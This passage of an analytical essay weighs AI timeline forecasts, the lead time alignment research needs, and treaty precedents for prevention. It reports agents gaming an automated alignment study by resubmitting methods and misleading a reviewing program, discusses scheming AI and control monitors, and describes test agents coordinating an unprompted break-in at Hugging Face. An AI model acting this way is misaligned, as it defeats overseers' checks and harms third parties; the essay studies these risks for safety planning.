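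The filtered model does include the feedback, and it gives the earliest date. To get this date, the group ran its model many times with different settings and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. These runs are outliers, because the model had given them a very low probability. In the middle run, AI has the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026.

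The evidence on that point is mixed. The AI Futures Project reported in August that, in preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on problems with checkable answers. But METR's staff found none of the AI-written designs for new tests useful. When the group added a second condition, that AI's contribution had been only 1.2 in May, the model's dates became later. It also tried to work out why its August model had been so wrong, but reached no strong conclusion. For these reasons, February 2027 is the least persuasive date in the table.

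Nearly every method in the table starts from METR's estimate or from figures that Anthropic supplied, so the table does not provide six separate confirmations of 2027. Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's automation figures and got near-full automation by the end of 2027, but this repeats one of the rows. If the true acceleration is 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution is about 1.24. That is hardly more than the 1.2 that the group tried for May, and it removes most of the reason for the November revision.

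### What the other forecasters are predicting

Some of the most alarming statements made in November concern events other than SAR. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. He sees "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or the government is overthrown. Mowshowitz thinks many people revised their timelines in response to METR's report, and in *Quickly, There's No Time* he summarises Christiano's view as a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. Christiano was describing a risk large enough to act on, not naming the most likely date.

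Cotra was talking about ability when she said that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". The word "naively" matters because extending a trend shows where it leads if nothing interferes, and her own forecast may be later. Mother Jones describes the fear of an overthrown government by May as an outlier, and reports that even most people who worry about AI takeover think such extreme risks are a few years away. The article also notes that this world is small (Cotra and Christiano are married), which is a reason not to count each alarmed voice as separate evidence.

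Mowshowitz expects SAR slightly later than the AI Futures Project does. He puts the chance that it arrives in 2027 at slightly under 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nobody slowed down and nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people are overreacting, but he thinks many of the revisions were overdue because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying much the same as METR.

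Later forecasts are often for harder milestones. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, examined Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI", meaning roughly an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields. It put the chance of this at about 6% by early 2027 and above 50% within ten years. The research group AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI academics, which gave a median of 2047, asked about machines that outperform humans at every possible task. An AI could replace a company's researchers long before that. Both estimates predate METR's assessment, so neither takes it into account. OpenAI's date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher is a company target rather than a forecast.

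Naam published in November, and he remains sceptical because of Google's and OpenAI's figures on their own research. He uses little or nothing from Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable detail. His findings and METR's therefore concern different companies and different kinds of task, so both could be correct.

They lead to different dates because of the gap between tests and real work. Naam estimates that gap at a factor of 33 to 41 and thinks it is growing. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* says the gap between METR's tasks and randomly chosen work inside AI companies looks like a factor of only 2 or 3 and doesn't seem to be growing rapidly. With horizons doubling every four months, a factor of 2 or 3 adds four to six months, and a factor of 33 adds twenty. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of success rate, since Naam's figures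 require AI to succeed 80% of the time.

The same Redwood Research article also contains some evidence for the sceptics. It estimates that the 50% horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check is about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, while its author had expected a factor of 4. If AI is improving fastest on such tasks, an index built from checkable tasks will exaggerate how fast it is improving at everything else. This is one of the doubts METR raised about its own estimate.

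### From forecasts to four bands

To get a range of deadlines from these forecasts, a planner first needs to choose one milestone. SAR is a good choice because the deadline for alignment probably falls near it. The planner then needs to convert forecasts of other events into dates for SAR, since the Automated Coder would come before it and AI that beats humans at every task would come after it.

The next step is to express each view as probabilities and average those. Averaging the dates instead can produce a meaningless deadline. Someone torn between 2027 and 2047 shouldn't plan for 2037, when neither view predicts anything special. Views that rest on the same evidence should share one weight, or that evidence will be counted several times.

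The example below reduces the debate to three views. Its weights and percentages are illustrative, and time runs from late November 2026.

| View | Weight | Under 1 year | 1–3 years | 3–6 years | Over 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR is right that progress has doubled, mostly because of AI | 40% | 45% | 40% | 10% | 5% |
| The AI Futures Project's August forecasts were about right | 40% | 10% | 35% | 25% | 30% |
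| Benchmarks reveal little about real research | 20% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 65% |

The first row falls between the views of the AI Futures Project, which thinks SAR is likely in 2027, and Mowshowitz. The second starts from Kokotajlo's 50% chance of SAR before 2029 and allows for the later forecasts of his colleagues. Brendan Halstead, for example, had given the Automated Coder alone a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. The third row represents the views of Naam and the surveyed academics, and it is the roughest because neither gives a probability for SAR. The first two views get equal weight because METR's range runs from a modest speed-up to a dramatic one, and outsiders can't see the evidence that would narrow it.

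The chance of SAR within a year is then 0.4 × 45% + 0.4 × 10% + 0.2 × 5%, or 23%. Before METR's assessment, a reader might have given 80% of the weight to the second view and 20% to the third, which makes the chance 9%.

The last step converts the SAR milestone into a deadline for alignment. Developers may rely on automated researchers before those researchers are good enough to count as SAR, so the example sets the deadline six months before SAR. If the chance of SAR is spread evenly within the middle bands, a quarter of the 1–3 year band (8 points) moves into the first band and a sixth of the 3–6 year band (3 points) moves into the second. About one point also leaves the last band.

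| Time from late November 2026 | SAR, before METR's assessment | SAR, now | Alignment deadline, now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 9% | 23% | 31% |
| 1–3 years | 30% | 32% | 27% |
| 3–6 years | 24% | 18% | 16% |
| Over 6 years | 37% | 27% | 26% |

The first band of the last column includes cases in which the deadline has already passed, because SAR before late May 2027 would put the deadline before today. For prevention, the SAR column is a reasonable first approximation of the deadline if thieves could soon copy such a system. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company built one soon, China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the weights.

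The result depends heavily on the weights. Giving the three views weights of 60%, 30% and 10% puts the chance that SAR arrives within a year at just over 30%, while weights of 20%, 40% and 40% reduce it to 15%. A reader with either set of weights would still have to plan both for SAR arriving within a year and for the years after 2027.

These forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows down. The AI Futures Project made that condition explicit only in August, after admitting that it had been unclear. The condition is right for judging prevention, which requires knowing how much time there would be without a treaty or a pause. A forecast that already included the chance of a halt would count prevention's success twice, once as extra time for alignment and again as a benefit of the halt. Anyone who wants to know when SAR will arrive does have to include that chance. If there were a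 one-in-five chance of a halt that began before SAR and lasted through the coming year, the 23% would fall to about 18%.

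## Estimating how long alignment research needs

The worked example gave a 31% chance that the deadline for alignment falls within a year. Whether the research can be finished in time also depends on how long it takes, and there is no past trend from which to estimate that. Nobody has aligned a superintelligence before, and researchers disagree about what evidence would show that one was aligned.

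An estimate therefore starts with the choice of a goal. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) requires a solution to include evidence and arguments that convince the machine-learning and safety communities. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, chose a much nearer goal in *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025). He asks that the first AI able to speed up alignment research greatly, perhaps tenfold, should not be scheming successfully. An AI schemes if it covertly pursues a hidden objective, and it succeeds if people neither detect nor stop it. Developers who reached this goal could give the rest of the problem to AI, but they wouldn't yet know how to align a superintelligence.

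People also disagree about what kind of work remains, which affects how a shorter timeline would harm the research. The remaining work may be a series of hard ideas, each building on the last, or engineering that has to wait for better models, or a large amount of labour that AI can supply.

### Work that extra people cannot shorten

Some alignment research is easy to divide among many people. A thousand people can record how a model behaves in a thousand situations in the same week. But the search for basic concepts, such as what it means for a mind to have a particular goal, may be almost impossible to divide. Somebody has to find a good idea, others have to learn it before they can see where it fails, and a better idea may come only from people who learned the first one early on. Parts of mathematics and physics have taken decades to repeat this process a few times.

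Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment needs some divisible work and three conceptual steps that must happen in order and take six years each. The three steps then take at least eighteen years. If the deadline is nineteen years away, a project that brings it forward by two years leaves only seventeen, which is too few even if the project also completes all the divisible work. Some researchers who see alignment this way therefore oppose safety work that also makes AI more capable.

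The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that turned to alignment around 2003, is the best-known group to doubt that alignment research will be ready in time. By December 2020, it had concluded that the research push it began in 2017 had largely failed. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI called it very unlikely that the field would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It thought people understood far too little about aligning systems smarter than themselves, and that most researchers were working on topics that miss the central difficulties or assume them away. It made policy and public communication its priorities. That December, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research "has gone far too slowly to prevent disaster".

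MIRI does not say how long alignment research needs, but its forecasts suggest a rough minimum. When it polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. MIRI thinks alignment is very unlikely to succeed on that schedule, so it presumably expects the work to take well over a decade. Two of its leading figures, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, would wait even longer. They think humanity should first enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. If they are right, a shorter timeline does little to reduce the chance of solving alignment in time, because the work would not have been finished by the later date either.

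A commenter on MIRI's update thinks researchers could solve the technical problem of alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner. The commenter counted only ten to twenty people who had tried to develop an original approach, many of whom shared the same background assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. To outsiders, physics would have looked stuck until just before his breakthrough.

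This reply has some force even if each line of thought is serial and can't be sped up by adding people, because more people can pursue more lines at once. If each independent attempt had a 5% chance of succeeding within ten years, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 54% with fifteen attempts and 95% with sixty. Attempts that share assumptions aren't fully independent, so the gain would depend on recruiting people who think differently from one another. The gain would also be much smaller if researchers had two years instead of ten.

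### Work that has to wait for better models

Many people at AI companies see alignment as mostly experimental. OpenAI called it "fundamentally a machine learning problem" in 2023, and expected to study many parts of it on the models available then. Other parts may have to wait for more advanced models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) point out in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that some failures are new in the most advanced models, or were too minor in weaker ones for anyone to build a test. If the most dangerous failures are like this, a year of research just before the deadline is more useful than a year now.

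The effect of a shorter timeline depends on which years are lost. Suppose the deadline is five years away, and models good enough for the important experiments will exist only during the last eighteen months. If a one-off jump in capability brings both those models and the deadline forward by two years, researchers still have their eighteen months and lose only earlier years, when they could have done less. If AI progress doubles in speed, the eighteen months become nine. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is evidence for the second, worse case.

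Even on this view, the early years still have some value, because researchers need tests and monitoring tools ready when the important models arrive. But those tools have limits. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute note that nobody can safely release a possibly misaligned superintelligence to see what it does. Researchers have to infer its behaviour from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, readings of a model's internal workings and experiments on weaker models. Evidence from a near-final model is more relevant, but researchers still have to judge what it implies.

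Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is optimistic about what careful developers can achieve, and writes of the risks that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei asserts the same for more powerful AI without explaining why, or how Anthropic would notice if it were wrong. Anyone who argues that alignment research needs only a short lead time has to answer that objection.

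### Handing the research to AI

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a goal of solving the core technical problems of superintelligence alignment within four years. It assigned the work to a new Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team was to receive 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike's view that this was probably more than humanity had spent on alignment research in total.

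The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and run it at very large scale. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike said the automated researchers would first work out how to align a better version of themselves, which would do the same for its successor, until one of them could work on aligning superintelligence. Under such a plan, the amount of research labour matters more than the number of years, and a company can get more labour by buying more chips.

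Leike wanted AI to take over 99% or even 99.9% of alignment research tasks. The last few per cent matter because the remaining human work limits how fast the research can go. If people still do 10% of the work at their usual pace, the research can go at most ten times as fast, however fast the AI is, and if they do 1%, it can go at most a hundred times as fast.

Sutskever and Leike both left in 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Its four years would have ended in mid-2027, so nobody can know whether they would have been enough. OpenAI never explained why it chose four years. It listed the parts of the problem (a training method, ways to check the result, and a stress test using deliberately misaligned models) but gave no schedule for any of them.

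The episode does show that a lead time assumes someone keeps funding the work. It also offers a weak test of the four-year estimate. SAR may now arrive in about the year when the team was due to finish, and Lifland and colleagues judge that companies are "not on track to align" such a system. Four years seems to have been too short at the level of effort that companies actually made.

### What the August 2026 study measured

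AI has since begun to do some of this research. In Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues published a broader study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They picked ten alignment failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers) and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief).

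For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, trained a small open model with it for about half an hour, sent the result to a separate program for scoring, and then tried again. The agents weren't allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model, and a monitor read their code before each run.

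The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The researchers combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

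According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they usually helped in Petri, a tool that stages conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

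For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because the humans could not test or revise their ideas, while each AI result was the best of about 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability checks and scored above zero. Anthropic's chart for deception shows 85% for the agents and 20% for humans, but the human figure averages six people's proposals, and the best AI method did only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues also don't treat the result as a direct contest.

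Labour is no longer scarce for this kind of research, because agents are much cheaper than people. An agent costs about $4 an hour, so five of them can work for 48 hours for $960, not counting the chips that train the models. Eight hours of one person's work costs $1,200.

But the agents mostly refined methods that people had already published. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used variants of one known technique. The agents also depended on good tests, because improvements aimed at a single benchmark did not carry over to others. Somebody has to notice a failure and build several ways of measuring it before the agents can start.

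The study leaves out failures that nobody can yet measure, and open-ended research whose results are hard to judge. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements survive heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks, which developers might well do afterwards.

Another test came closer to what Leike had in mind. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for Petri, the tool that produced these scores, and the early version had already received some alignment training. The two models were also only two points apart on Epoch AI's capabilities index, so the result is weak evidence about aligning a much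 smarter successor.

The agents' speed depended on short experiments. Each agent tried about thirty methods in at most two days. If a failure appeared only after an AI had worked for three days, thirty consecutive attempts would take three months. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

### If AI speeds up both fields equally

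An AI that can do alignment research can presumably also make AI more capable, which would bring the deadline closer. When Filan raised this kind of worry, Leike answered that far more people work on capabilities than on alignment. He argued that if both communities benefit equally from automation, alignment gains more because it is smaller.

The simplest version of this argument doesn't depend on the difference in size. Suppose that at today's pace the deadline is six years away and alignment needs five years. If AI triples the speed of both, the deadline comes in two years, but alignment takes only one year and eight months. The deadline comes four years sooner, but researchers have done as much work by then as they would have done by the old deadline.

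This applies only when the deadline gets earlier because AI is speeding up research. Forecasters also move their dates earlier when they learn that a milestone requires less than they thought, as Kokotajlo did when he lowered the task horizon he expects an Automated Coder to need. Such a discovery leaves alignment researchers with less time and doesn't help them work faster.

The argument also depends on what "equally" means. If 100 people worked on alignment and 1,000 on capabilities, adding 1,000 AI researchers of human ability to each field would multiply alignment labour by eleven but only double capabilities labour, which is the advantage Leike describes. If companies instead divided AI labour in proportion to current staff, both fields would grow by the same factor and the advantage would disappear.

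Companies could also give almost all of their computing power to capabilities research. OpenAI tried to prevent this by pledging 20% to alignment, but the pledge covered only the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so the share would have shrunk as the company bought more. Hobbhahn states that his plan assumes company leaders would use their first automated researchers for safety, but a company that fears losing a race has a strong reason not to.

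#### Steps that stay slow

The argument also assumes that AI can speed up every part of the work. Let L be the time alignment needs at today's pace, T the time until the deadline at today's pace, f the fraction of alignment work that AI can't speed up, and k the factor by which it speeds up everything else, including capabilities. Alignment takes fL + (1 − f)L/k years and the deadline arrives after T/k, so alignment is on time only if

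L × (1 + f(k − 1)) ≤ T

With L at five years and T at six, the slow part has to be very short:

| Speed-up of both fields | Time until the deadline | Longest slow part that alignment can afford |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 3.5 years | 17 months |
| 3 times | 2 years | 6 months |
| 10 times | 7 months | 6 weeks |

The first row uses AI's estimated contribution at Anthropic today. At that speed, alignment research can include more than a year of slow work and still finish on time, but at ten times the speed, a single long experiment could make the research late.

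Capabilities research has slow steps too. Leike pointed out that large training runs take months, so an AI that found a better training method couldn't use it at once. If half a year of the six years can't be shortened, a threefold speed-up puts the deadline at two years and four months, and alignment can include up to a full year of slow work and still finish in time. For very large speed-ups, the outcome depends almost entirely on which field has more slow work left, and nobody has measured this for either field. Alignment probably has more if it still needs several new concepts in sequence and people must understand each one before trusting it.

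#### Results that are hard to check

A capabilities researcher can train a model, test it and know within hours or days whether a change helped. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers lack such feedback because they have to judge what an indirect test reveals about a system they can't safely test directly. Human judgements on such questions often err in the same direction, and an AI trained to win human approval will learn to make the mistakes that people don't notice.

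They also worry about how people combine the evidence. Suppose three tests would each miss a scheming model one time in ten. If the tests are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand. If they share a blind spot, perhaps because copies of the same AI designed them, all three miss it one time in ten. Studies that are each correct can therefore produce far too much confidence when combined. In other sciences, later work eventually exposes such errors, but here a developer might discover the mistake only after deploying a dangerous system.

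In the example without slow steps, alignment research needs at least five-sixths of the speed-up that capabilities research gets. If capabilities research becomes three times as fast, alignment research must become at least 2.5 times as fast. The August study suggests that it could do so for failures with good benchmarks. There is no comparable evidence for research that is hard to judge, and people would have to either check its results at human speed or accept them without a proper check.

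Developers could train AI on similar questions that people can judge, and hope the skill carries over. They could also use scalable oversight, in which AI helps people evaluate difficult work, for example by breaking it into smaller pieces. Bowkis and colleagues consider these the leading options, but neither yet solves the problem of combining related evidence.

#### Researchers that may be misaligned

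The automated researchers could be dangerous. In a South China Morning Post report on the Superalignment team, the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy objected that the first human-level AI could run amok before anyone got it to solve safety problems. Leike replied that an AI can be useful without being good at the most dangerous things, such as deceiving people or copying itself out of the company, and that developers can measure those abilities separately. They can also give it small, well-defined tasks. That makes it less capable, but a company can tolerate the inefficiency because an automated researcher doesn't have to compete in the market.

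Current AI systems cheat, though mostly in clumsy ways. In the August study, Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. The monitor could catch this partly because the agents wrote down what they were doing, and Anthropic warns that future models may not. Bowkis and colleagues add that an AI with no hidden aims could still produce misleading research, so a reliable test for scheming would remove only part of the risk.

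Equal acceleration of alignment and capabilities research therefore protects alignment work with good benchmarks and short experiments much more than it protects conceptual work or the final judgement that a system is safe. If the timeline shrinks by three years because AI is doing more of the research, alignment probably loses less than three years' worth of progress, but still a good deal.

### What a few years allow

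Hobbhahn asked what a company could do if it believed it would build AGI by 2027 and refused to delay by more than three months. He assumed there would be no scientific breakthrough or international treaty, and that only improved versions of existing tools would be available. He wanted a first automated researcher that isn't successfully scheming, and security strong enough that neither thieves nor the AI itself could take the model's weights. Without that security, whoever ran the model might not use the safety measures.

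Most of the work he considers essential is practical. Developers should keep models reasoning in words that people can read, provided those words reflect the real reasons for what the models do. They should monitor that reasoning and the models' actions in detail, and develop "control" methods, which aim to get useful work from an AI safely even if it is scheming and hides its thoughts. All of this requires better tests and a better understanding of when and why scheming appears.

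Fundamental research comes second in his plan. He wants it to continue, but thinks that with two or three years left, it is too risky to bet on solving the basic problems first. He suggests that researchers might instead write a hundred project proposals for automated researchers to carry out later. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030. Because the timing is uncertain, it proposes an "anytime" approach, meaning one that developers could put into practice quickly if such AI arrived early.

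Some of Hobbhahn's items have long lead times. He doubted that a company could adopt the strictest recommended security within two or three years, and thought it probably impossible to build the safety culture he wanted. Certain security measures take years to develop, so a company has to begin them well before it automates its research, while they still seem unnecessary. If the company succeeded, he imagined the first automated researchers doing a hundred years of human safety research in less than one. By the earlier arithmetic, that is possible only if less than 1% of the work stays at human speed.

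### Low, middle and high lead times

The estimates below apply these views from late November 2026. The amounts of work are rough judgements. Each lead time is the time for the work that AI can't shorten, plus the time for the remaining work divided by AI's speed-up.

| Estimate | Work at human speed | Part AI can't shorten | Lead time if AI doubles the pace | Lead time if AI quadruples it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
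| Low | 2.5 years | 6 months | 1.5 years | 1 year |
| Middle | 10 years | 2 years | 6 years | 4 years |
| High | Over 20 years | 20 years | Over 20 years | Over 20 years |

The low estimate is two and a half years, the midpoint of Hobbhahn's range of two to three years, and it uses his criterion for when the work is finished. It assumes that better versions of current tools are enough to justify trusting the first automated researchers, and that those researchers can then do the remaining work. The half-year beyond two years allows for long tests on near-final models. Work done since January 2025 could shorten the estimate, but a company that hasn't started on security may need longer.

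The middle estimate is the time needed to produce evidence that convinces experts that a method works for superintelligence. The ten-year figure comes from the commenter who disagreed with MIRI, so it is weakly supported. Two of those years are for ideas and checks that have to happen in sequence. A fourfold speed-up of the other eight brings the total to four years, which is how long OpenAI gave itself in 2023, when it also expected AI to do most of the research.

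The high estimate assumes that alignment requires four conceptual steps of five years each and that nobody can trust an AI to take them, so faster AI doesn't change the estimate. It fits MIRI's pessimism, although MIRI has never published such a number.

The low estimate assumes that automated researchers that pass Hobbhahn's test would go on to solve the harder problem, since it includes no time for people to do so. The high estimate assumes that AI can't help find new concepts. The August study doesn't settle whether either assumption is right, because its agents worked on known failures and mostly used known methods.

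## Estimating how long laws and treaties need

Governments have limited dangerous technologies before, so estimates for prevention, unlike those for alignment, can start from precedents. In each successful case, people recognised a danger, somebody proposed a rule, the parties agreed on a text, the text entered into force, and enforcement began to work. Enforcement has to be working before the deadline for prevention, because a signature alone won't stop a developer who expects nobody to check.

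### How long five treaties took

The Partial Test Ban Treaty was signed more than nine years after a test ban was first proposed, though the final negotiations took only ten days. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread fallout over islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A month later Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, proposed a halt to nuclear testing. The US, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a complete ban in 1958, but they couldn't agree on how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow. In early 1963 the Americans wanted seven a year and the Soviets offered three. Negotiators then met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and finished a text by 25 July by leaving out underground tests, which were hard to detect without inspectors. The three governments signed the treaty in August, and it entered into force in October.

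President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, in December 1953, eight years after Hiroshima. Governments agreed on its statute in October 1956 and it came into being in July 1957, but its board didn't approve general rules for inspections until January 1961.

Ireland proposed an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons in October 1958. The resulting Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. The first full inspection agreement under it, with Finland, took effect in February 1972. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered an Iraqi weapons programme that routine inspections had missed, and the IAEA adopted a stronger model for inspections in 1997.

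The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including CFCs, once common in spray cans and refrigerators. Two chemists warned about CFCs in June 1974, and Nordic governments proposed international controls in April 1983. Countries signed the protocol in September 1987. It entered into force in January 1989, and its first limits applied that July.

The Chemical Weapons Convention took longest. Armies first used poison gas on a large scale in 1915, and a 1925 agreement banned its use but not its manufacture. Disarmament negotiators began discussing a fuller ban in 1968. Governments signed the convention in January 1993, and it entered into force in April 1997. By then a preparatory commission had recruited and trained inspectors, so inspections started that June.

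### How long AI laws have taken

The European Commission set out its plans for an AI law in February 2020 and proposed the AI Act in April 2021. EU governments gave their final approval in May 2024, and the Act entered into force that August. The Commission gained the power to fine makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, only in August 2026. Duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to start the same month. The EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

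American states have moved faster. In March 2025, New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The governor signed it in December, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits of AI developers, but only from 2028.

The table below gives the length of each stage in years, calculated from whole months. For the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it uses the bombing of Hiroshima as the date the danger was recognized. For the EU, it uses the Commission's 2020 plans. For New York, it uses May 2023, when the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

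| Case | Danger to proposal | Proposal to agreement | Agreement to entry into force | Entry into force to enforcement | Proposal to enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 13.2 | 9.8 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 13.3 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 0.1 | 9.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Montreal Protocol | 8.8 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 53 | about 24.5 | 4.3 | 0.2 | about 29 |
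| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 1.2 | 3.1 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | 1.2 | 3.1 | 0.3 | 3.3 to 4.0 | 6.7 to 7.3 |
| RAISE Act | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.1 | not yet known | at least 1.8 |

The AI laws were quick compared with the treaties, but they require much less than preventing superintelligence would. Developers must document, report and reduce risks, but none of these laws limits how capable an AI system may become. A rule that stopped companies from building their most valuable product would meet far more resistance.

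### Which stages are slow by nature

In four of the five treaties, reaching agreement took longer than the two later stages combined, though little of that time was spent drafting. The test ban negotiators needed ten days once their governments were willing to settle for a partial ban. They had spent nearly all of the preceding nine years waiting for their governments to accept one.

The time from agreement to entry into force depends largely on how many countries have to ratify, which the drafters choose. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications, while the Partial Test Ban Treaty needed three. The US Senate approved the test ban fifty days after it was signed. A treaty between two countries could therefore enter into force within a few months. A US president could also skip the Senate by making an executive agreement instead, although a later president could drop it more easily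 than a treaty.

Enforcement is the stage most likely to be slow even when governments want to move quickly, because someone has to write standards, recruit and train inspectors, and negotiate access to the places they will inspect. But governments can do much of this preparation while they wait for ratification, as they did for the chemical weapons inspectors. The IAEA's delay of three and a half years was also partly political, because some of that time was spent on disputes about whether it should inspect at all. How long it would take to detect a hidden AI project is a separate technical question.

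A national law can pass even faster than a treaty. President Bush signed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded police and surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Officials had wanted many of its provisions before the attacks, so Congress didn't have to write the law from scratch.

An American law therefore seems to need weeks of serial time, and a simple agreement between two countries seems to need months, plus the time needed for enforcement. The remaining years in the table are mostly political delay. Historical averages predict that delay poorly because it can end within weeks of a crisis or last for decades.

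### What earlier shocks achieved

A warning shot could end the delay, though past treaties still came months or years after one. Nuclear fallout in March 1954 led to a test ban proposal within a month, but governments took nine more years to sign a treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 came after four years of detailed negotiations, and governments signed the test ban ten months later. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments had adopted a general convention on the ozone layer two months before, and they signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after the report.

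A shock seems to lead to an agreement faster when negotiators already have a text and know what they disagree about. Three cases can't establish this, and each had other causes. For example, the leading American producer of CFCs expected to sell substitutes, and by 1963 both superpowers could continue testing nuclear weapons underground. Companies that want to build superintelligence have no obvious counterpart to either advantage.

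### After the Hugging Face attack

AI had its own warning shot between 11 and 13 July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Nobody had told them to attack the company, and their main aim seemed to be learning how the test's scoring program worked.

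By September world leaders were discussing the incident. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that a UN-backed scientific panel cited the attack when it warned that safeguards were "unravelling". The same day, a group of 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that humans must keep control of AI. The next day President Trump rejected the idea of governing AI internationally.

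#### The White House accord

On 29 September, eleven weeks after the attack, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence", Trump's name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises its measures as internal controls, audits and board oversight, all voluntary.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists some dates that the companies accepted on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By the same date, the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance.

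If they keep to these dates, the first auditors will be at work less than six months after the attack, faster than any law in the table worked. But the companies can withdraw without penalty, and an audit doesn't limit what they may build. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. In December it was still voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

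#### Talks between the US and China

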